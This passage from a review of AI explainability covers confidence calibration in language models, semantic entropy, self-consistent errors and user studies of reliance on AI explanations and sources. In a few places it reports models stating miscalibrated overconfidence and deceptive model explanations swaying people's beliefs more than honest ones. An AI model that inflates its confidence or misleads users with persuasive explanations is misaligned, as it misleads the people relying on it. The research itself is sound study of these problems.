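A model usually receives a video as a series of still frames, so the methods for images also apply to video, though there are far more patches to explain. Asadi and colleagues included two video benchmarks among the six in their image-removal tests, with up to 50 frames per clip, and models could answer many of those questions without the video too. Removing the whole video doesn't show whether the model used the order of events. To test that, a researcher would have to shuffle the frames or remove the one in which the event happens. Li and colleagues also applied TAM to video, but they judged the results by looking at examples and didn't measure them.

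Li and colleagues call audio under-explored. An audio model converts short stretches of sound into vectors, much as an image model converts patches. In 2025, Zang and colleagues found that language models without audio input scored up to 56% on MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice test about pieces of music. That matched or beat most models that received the audio. The same year, Morais and Fuentes applied MM-SHAP to two audio models on that test. The more accurate model relied more on the text, but both could locate important sounds in the recording, so a low audio share didn't mean that they had ignored it. Two models and one music test provide little evidence about speech, where tone of voice can change what a sentence means. Explanations of audio are also harder to present, because few people can read a heatmap laid over a graph of sound frequencies. Playing the highest-scoring stretch of sound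 would probably be more useful.

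## Confidence estimates and how well they match accuracy

A confidence estimate for the warfarin answer gives the user a probability that the answer is right, so that she can decide whether to act on it or call a pharmacist first. It doesn't explain why the model wrote "No". A weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain is useful if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts this, even if nobody can follow her reasoning. Confidence estimates can therefore support extrinsic trust, which comes from a record of behaviour. They can also do this for individual answers, whereas a system's overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show which answers are wrong.

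### The probability of a sentence

A film-review classifier gives each label a probability, so "positive, 0.9" directly estimates the chance that the label is right. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, so the probability of a single meaning is split among the different ways to word it. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. If each token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.36, even if the model's only uncertainty is about wording. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens, though Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, concede that this has little theoretical justification.

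The probabilities of every wording of the same advice add up to the chance that the model will give that advice, not the chance that the advice is true. If the training data repeats a misconception often enough, the model may state it with a probability close to one.

### Checking confidence against results

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

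$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

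A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 130 of its 200 answers right, so if it had stated 65% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant 65% scores 0.5, and the model's actual confidence scores only 0.55.

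The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The model's two levels of confidence give a score of 0.245, which is worse than the 0.228 it would get by stating 65% for every answer.

### Ways to estimate confidence

Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single token. They become much less informative when the model reasons before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however uncertain the earlier reasoning was. A variant called P(True) measures confidence as the probability the model gives to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked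 whether it is true.

A user can also ask any chatbot how confident it is. The reply is generated text, so it picks up human habits such as rounding. In the same study, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. The form of the request also affects the answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number.

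Another method is to ask the question several times, with random sampling, and count how many answers agree. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that agreement was closely related to accuracy on school mathematics problems and suggested using it as an uncertainty estimate. Software can easily compare numbers, but comparing written answers requires a way to recognise that "No, avoid it" and "Don't combine them" are the same answer.

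### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues group the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question, and a language model makes that judgement. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$SE=-\sum_c P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x)$$

P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers that fall in group c can replace it.

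Suppose ten samples of the warfarin answer include seven that advise against ibuprofen, two that only tell the user to ask a pharmacist, and one that allows a low dose. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80\ \text{nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of zero, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30 nats. An entropy based on exact wording would also be 2.30 nats if all ten answers were worded differently, even if they all meant the same thing.

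The entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. If the judge groups "ask a pharmacist" with advice against ibuprofen, one group has nine answers, the other has one, and the entropy falls to 0.33. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

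Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, while P(True) and entropy over exact wordings both scored about 0.7. These figures come from older models such as Llama 2. For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

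This sampling takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a statistical estimate that needs less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations without repeated sampling.

### Declining to answer

A developer can use any of these scores to make a system abstain when confidence is below a threshold. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and abstaining is worth 0, the system should answer only when

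$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer about medicines does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is 0.8. The model in the calibration example would give its "90%" answers and withhold the others. Since only 70% of those "90%" answers are right, each has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and the system would do better to withhold them too.

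Researchers often avoid this problem by having the model refuse a fixed share of questions, starting with those that have the lowest confidence scores, and measuring accuracy on the rest. This tests whether the scores rank answers well, but a developer can't tell from it whether the remaining answers are reliable enough for medical advice.

### Calibration in recent models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones.

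To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also had to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers took the true probabilities from US life tables. The models' stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, and the true figure was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true figure was 92%.

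The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The two groups also differed in size, age and developer, so reasoning may not be the cause. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it changes only GPT-5's reasoning effort. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so more reasoning helped only up to a point. The paper also cites a benchmark on which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

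The study's test has 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that a model can't be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, 0.103, close to the single human tester's 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, although the study treats it as a measure of calibration. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories but still scored much better than random guessing at 25%, which is perfectly calibrated.

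*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of proof tasks. Some other models' stated confidence was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits models from six developers, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100, while Fable 5 used more of the scale. Across all the models, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence above 80. That share alone doesn't prove miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and gets 950 right will also have 50 errors at 95% confidence. Stronger evidence of miscalibration is that models were right far less than 90% of the time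 when they stated 90 to 100% confidence.

### Confidence with documents and images

Retrieved documents can make answers more accurate, but they can also make a model more confident in wrong answers. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models three Wikipedia passages with each question. Expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over four question sets, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and the search method.

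They then controlled which passages two of the models received. Adding passages that contradicted the correct one made calibration much worse, because the models made more mistakes but stated about the same confidence as before. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a single helpful passage among ten greatly improved calibration, while ten unhelpful ones made it worse. The warfarin system's confidence would therefore depend partly on whether the search had found the right leaflet, which the user can't see.

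Liu and colleagues improved calibration by training models on about 2,000 examples. Under one of their rules, a model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other. That seems a poor rule for medical leaflets, since an old leaflet may contradict a new one and the model's knowledge may be as old as the older leaflet.

Irrelevant images can also raise confidence, as the random crops did for DeepEyes. A model that ignores the picture but guesses well from the question alone can still be well calibrated, so ECE may not reveal the problem. To check the warfarin system, a developer could blur the label and see whether the stated confidence falls.

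### What post-training does

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. Michael and colleagues suggest that one reason is that if people prefer answers that sound confident, training on their preferences will teach a model to sound confident.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards correct answers. Such a reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no reason to state an honest one. Developers can add a reward based on the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

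$$R(q)=-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big],\qquad \frac{dR}{dq}=2(p-q)$$

The reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability.

Training models for calibration hasn't been enough in practice. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, even models trained explicitly for calibration mostly stated the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the problem to the values a model tends to state before reinforcement learning. If a model nearly always states 95%, it rarely states 40%, so training has few chances to reward it for doing so. The paper's remedy is to train the model to state a wider range of values before reinforcement learning, using targets taken from its own repeated attempts at each question. This improved calibration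 across 16 benchmarks.

Training can also make a model's errors easier for users to notice. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's errors came with low confidence after calibration training, and its reasoning was no less accurate than before. The paper argues that the pretrained model already contained the necessary signal and that training taught the model to express it in words.

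### Making the same mistake every time

Agreement between samples is a poor guide to accuracy when the model repeats the same mistake. Semantic entropy detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, but Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, for example because it learned them from its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer, and that answer was wrong. They then tested four kinds of detector on such errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions:

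| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from its definition, because entropy is close to zero when every sample agrees, and a correct answer can't score much lower. The drop for the other methods is more informative because they don't compare samples. Larger models made fewer errors that varied across samples but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

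A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read the answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the score from a probe on the answering model. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set. The method should help least with popular misconceptions, which both models may have learned.

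Reasoning makes the problem worse by making a model's wrong answers more likely to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights were identical in both modes. He drew eight answers to each question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, and it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems.

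Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. However, checking whether answers agree would be less likely to expose the remaining errors. Token probabilities also became less dependable. For the smaller model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

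Repeated sampling also can't detect a fault in the input. If the warfarin system misreads the label once and then generates ten answers from the misread name, all ten may agree with each other but describe the wrong drug.

### Explaining where the doubt comes from

A figure such as 60% doesn't tell the user what to check. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, published at ACL 2026, tried to turn uncertainty into text she can act on. Their system, CLUE, receives a claim and two pieces of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. It works in three steps:

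- **Measure the uncertainty.** CLUE calculates the entropy of the three verdicts' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.94 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10.
- **Find agreements and conflicts.** It takes the attention head in the last layer that matters most to the verdict, and uses the head's weights to link phrases in the claim with phrases in the evidence, and phrases in one piece of evidence with phrases in the other. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
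- **Write the explanation.** The model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its certainty. In a second version, CLUE also reduces the model's attention to everything outside those phrases while it writes.

For the warfarin system, the result might read, "I am unsure because leaflet 1 says never to combine the drugs, while leaflet 2 allows a short course under supervision." The user would then know which sentences to show a pharmacist.

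To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the words that change the entropy most, so the score is the correlation between the size of a word's effect on entropy and whether the explanation mentions it. Asking the model directly to explain its uncertainty gave correlations between −0.03 and −0.13, which means the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that changed the entropy less. CLUE's correlations were positive but no higher than 0.10, and its explanations left out most of the phrase pairs they were supposed to cover.

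Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the direct request and one from each version of CLUE. CLUE's explanations came first 67 to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and the dataset. These figures appear to combine the two versions, which would together come first 67% of the time by chance. CLUE's share was barely above that on overall quality (68%). Its advantage was clearer on helpfulness (73%) and on avoiding irrelevant or repeated information (76%), although the raters' agreement with one another was moderate to low.

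People slightly preferred the less faithful version of CLUE. Sun and colleagues think this is because the other version stuck closely to the selected phrases, some of which were only fragments. They also acknowledge that CLUE covers only doubt that comes from conflicting evidence. It does not cover cases where the model is unsure because neither leaflet mentions ibuprofen.

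## How explanations change what people believe and rely on

Sun and colleagues had people rank explanations of uncertainty by preference. These rankings don't show whether an explanation would have stopped someone from accepting a wrong answer. To find that out, researchers have to give people AI answers, some of them wrong, and record which ones they accept.

### How the experiments work

Researchers usually use questions with known answers. They collect the AI's answers in advance and choose the questions so that the AI is right a fixed share of the time, often 50 or 60%. Some participants see only the AI's answer, while others also see an explanation, links or a probability. All participants then give their own answer.

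Agreement is the share of the AI's right answers that people follow. Recovery is the share of its wrong answers for which people reject the AI's choice and pick the right one. If the AI is right with frequency a, and people have agreement A and recovery R, then

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,A+(1-a)\,R$$

Suppose people use an AI to help answer yes-or-no questions about whether two medicines are safe together. When they see only its answer, they follow it 70% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. With an explanation, they follow it 80% and 60% of the time. The explanations make people more likely to follow the AI but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy still rises from 68% to 76%. If it is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 60%. The same explanations can therefore look helpful or useless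 depending on the accuracy of the AI the researchers chose.

### What ratings leave out

Asking people how much they trust a system, or how they rate an explanation, is easier than measuring recovery. But a persuasive explanation can score as well on such questions as a good one.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight two-choice factual questions each, along with responses from a fictional model that was right half the time. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each one was correct. People rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Explanations raised these ratings about equally for right and wrong answers. When there were no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51. Answers without explanations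 or sources scored below 3.

Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In the first of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid from eight options. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The sample was small, and having already answered twice may have made the students reluctant to change their answers again.

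Danry and colleagues reported in 2025 that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Researchers who find that explanations increase trust therefore need to know whether they also increase trust in wrong answers.

### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

In their second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each. One group of 20 worked alone, and four groups of 20 received AI answers that were right on six puzzles and wrong on four. One of the four groups saw only the answers. The other three also saw either an explanation from a language model, a heatmap of the regions that affected the AI's choice, or the AI's probability for each option.

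Students working alone got 24.6% right. The groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Nearly all the benefit came from the AI's answer alone. A student who copied the AI every time would have scored 60%.

The third study used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with 80 students in groups of 20. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

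| Task and support | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: explanation by language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

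On the puzzles, participants who saw the language model's explanations made 13 recoveries out of 80 chances, compared with 30 out of 80 for those who saw probabilities. The test across all four AI-supported groups fell just short of significance (p = .055). The groups also saw answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers and explanations in the explanation group, while DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, produced the answers behind the heatmaps and probabilities. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each condition to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so Claude's mistakes may have been harder to notice than DCNet's.

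On the logic questions, this comparison is cleaner because ChatGPT-5 produced all the AI answers and model-written explanations. Explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone, and people did better with them than the AI did by itself. Accuracy was significantly higher with explanations than with any other kind of support. The result for recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for the differences in accuracy and in recovery, probably through a copying error. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

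The students' trust ratings reflected little of this. Average trust on the logic questions was 4.45 out of 5 with ChatGPT-5's explanations, 4.00 with probabilities and 3.80 with expert explanations, and the differences were not significant. Average trust was higher with probabilities than with expert explanations, although the students who saw probabilities got fewer questions right.

### More persuasive wording

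In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters. Their 320 participants read short tables about real people and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o gave them predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Each group saw these predictions either alone or with explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

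The researchers predicted before collecting data that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy and raise reliance. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but the increase for somewhat persuasive explanations was not significant. Extremely persuasive explanations seem to have put some people off, but they also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of overstatement.

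Accuracy didn't rise with reliance, even though the AI was usually right. Marusich and colleagues found a possible reason in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. Telling people the outcome after every decision didn't prevent this.

The tasks gave readers little chance to catch a mistake. An explanation might be that a student is likely to pass because they study regularly and have never failed a class, which is reasonable even if the student goes on to fail. These facts were already in the table, and nothing in the explanation could help readers identify the exceptions.

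This result fits earlier work on predictive models. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. But Leichtmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival.

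### Links that people rarely open

Kim and colleagues varied whether answers included explanations and sources. Each of the 308 participants saw one right and one wrong answer from Theta in each of four conditions: with an explanation, with three links, with both, and with neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers.

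| Shown with the answer | Followed Theta when it was right | Followed Theta when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance when Theta was right and reduced it when Theta was wrong. In the first row, where answers came without explanations or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

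The best design depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the formula above gives them an accuracy of 72% with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Explanations alone and sources alone would perform equally well if the AI were right about 75% of the time. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the calculation shows that sources beat explanations in this experiment partly because the AI was wrong half the time.

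Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. Those who clicked still answered incorrectly nearly two thirds of the time. They may also have been more careful to begin with, so the links don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

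A smaller study by the same researchers suggests that free conversation doesn't solve the problem. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, with as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7. They then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or a step-by-step explanation. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose more often than it fell.

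### Links that don't work

Search engines now show people model-written answers they didn't ask for. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real queries through Google in each of seven countries in autumn 2024. Google returned an AI answer for 51% of the health queries.

In a separate preregistered experiment, 4,927 American adults each read nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of these ratings, on a seven-point scale, was the measure of trust. Adding references with links raised trust by only 0.09 points, though the effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology.

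Some of the answers had a broken, irrelevant or invented link, but trust in them was only 0.02 points lower, not a significant difference. This is close to the test of warranted trust that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed, in which researchers secretly make a system worse and see whether trust falls.

The change was mild, however. The researchers altered one reference in seven of the nine answers and left the other two answers alone because their original references were already faulty. Someone who opened one of the unaltered links might have found nothing wrong. The result shows that people don't react to an occasional bad link, but their trust might not survive if every link failed. Several questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, also had no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether references led people to believe anything false.

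Li and Aral also tested what they call an explanation, a general account of how Google's AI search works, with its advantages and limitations. People read it before they saw any answers, and it had no effect on average trust. This result does not show whether explaining a particular answer affects trust.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

The citation audits show how often a link fails to support a claim, but that matters to users only if they check the source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easy by letting participants open two documents on the same screen as each claim. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false and a percentage for the AI's certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty from CLUE, the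 system that links agreeing and conflicting phrases. Instead of an explanation, the control group saw a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage.

People opened the documents far more than Kim's participants opened links. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions. Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those with uncertainty explanations and 57% of those with verdict explanations.

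Even so, explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. Participants used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, with similar figures in all three groups. The experiment had enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

That 36% is much lower than the share of wrong answers Kim's participants followed, but Warren's participants faced a different choice. Warren and colleagues asked people either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research". Someone with a slight doubt could choose more research without saying what the right answer was. In early trials, the researchers asked for a verdict of true or false, and people mostly read the documents and ignored the AI. They changed the question to draw attention back to the AI. Everyone also had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show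 how people would have done without them.

People may not be able to judge the quality of the evidence they are given. The researchers hid the documents' sources to stop participants relying on familiar names. Some participants then tried to guess the sources, and treated documents with statistics as more credible. The warfarin user would probably benefit from seeing the relevant sentence of the leaflet beside the answer, but she would also need to know who published the leaflet and when.

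The uncertainty explanations were sometimes confusing. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. According to one document, a professor had not said this. The explanation cited this denial as a reason to be more certain that the claim was false, but also cited a fragment of the same sentence, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as a reason to be less certain. One participant called the AI's explanations helpful for some claims and contradictory for others.

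### Showing how sure the model is

A probability can help people only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. This may explain why Cohen and colleagues found that showing probabilities had different effects in their two tasks. On the puzzles, DCNet often spread its probability over several options, which could alert students that its answer might be wrong. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a wrong answer a very high probability. The puzzle probabilities were informative enough to support a simple rule, which takes the AI's answer when its leading option is more than ten percentage points ahead and otherwise keeps the student's. Applied to the existing responses, the rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with the students' 60.5%, but nobody has tested it on new people.

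People respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants, who couldn't know this, used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts but 47% of the low-certainty ones. Outside the laboratory, a badly calibrated model could mislead its users in the same way.

A model's wording can also fail to show how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared language models' confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. According to Marusich and colleagues, people tended to overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its explanation. In the warfarin case, for example, the model might give "No" a probability of 0.6, while a user who reads three fluent sentences about bleeding might put the chance that "No" is correct at 0.9.

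Hedged wording is one way to close that gap. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. Bo and colleagues (2025) found that a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while some other measures reduced over-reliance but made people slower. Unlike a permanent disclaimer, a hedge can show which answers are doubtful if it appears more often with wrong ones.

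Li and Aral highlighted text in AI search answers, using green for statements that online sources supported and orange for statements they contradicted. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was lower still when only the orange appeared. The researchers added the colours by hand after checking online sources, although the paper describes them as showing the AI's confidence in its own conclusions. Readers may well be right to trust an answer less when part of it is disputed, but the experiment could not show whether the lower trust was justified.

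### Language models as narrators

A table of Shapley values is hard to read, so some researchers have a language model turn it into prose. Zytek and colleagues' 2024 system, Explingo, uses one model to write the narrative and another to grade it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Marusich and colleagues report that Explingo's narratives were accurate and complete but sometimes long.

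Martens and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of narrative on people. General users found the narratives more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for Shapley-based explanations and 90% for counterfactuals. The Shapley-based narratives also greatly improved people's scores on questions about how the model made its predictions, which is much better evidence of a benefit than the ratings. But they didn't change how often people's decisions matched the model's.

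A narrative based on feature scores is faithful only if the scores reflect the model and the prose reflects the scores. Suppose a credit model rejects an applicant, and "eight months in current job" has the largest negative score. The language model writing the narrative might say that her short employment history suggests an unstable income. The scores don't measure instability, so this is a guess at why a lender would care, and a reader can't distinguish it from the part that came from the credit model. A second language model that grades the text could catch such additions, but it might also make the same assumption and miss them.

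### When can readers catch a mistake?

Explanations helped with logic questions but not with puzzles or predictions about students. They may help when readers can check them. A reader can see the whole argument in an explanation of a logic question, but can't look up whether a student will pass.

Theta's wrong explanations offer some support for this. Three of the 12 contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. With only three such questions, the difference could come from the questions themselves. Si and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in a fact-checking study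 with 16 people in each condition.

The puzzle results are evidence against the suggestion, at least in its simple form. Everything a student needed to check Claude's explanation was on the screen, yet explanations didn't improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues point out that matching a verbal description to a grid of shapes takes extra mental work, so checking may be possible but too difficult for most people. The results on logic questions are inconsistent. Expert explanations were short and on the same subject, but students did much worse with them than with ChatGPT-5's. When Bo and colleagues gave people LSAT questions and help from a language model that was right half the time, accuracy rose by 10%, but people still did 4% worse than the model alone.

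The prompts may account for part of the difference. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice for the puzzles, but asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option for the logic questions. A student who reads a case for each option may notice that another option sounds stronger than the AI's pick, which she couldn't do if the AI defended only its pick. The source of the expert explanations also covered the wrong options, so if students saw all of that text, covering every option isn't enough by itself.

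A better hypothesis is that an explanation helps when it includes a detail that readers can easily check and that is likely to look wrong when the answer is wrong. For example, a user holding a box of medicine can check "The label reads warfarin" against the box and see at once if the system misread it. "Warfarin slows clotting" wouldn't help her catch that mistake, because it is true whatever drug she is holding. None of these experiments tested the hypothesis properly, which would require keeping the model, the questions and the length of the explanations the same and changing only whether they include such a detail.

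### Students, crowdworkers and small payments

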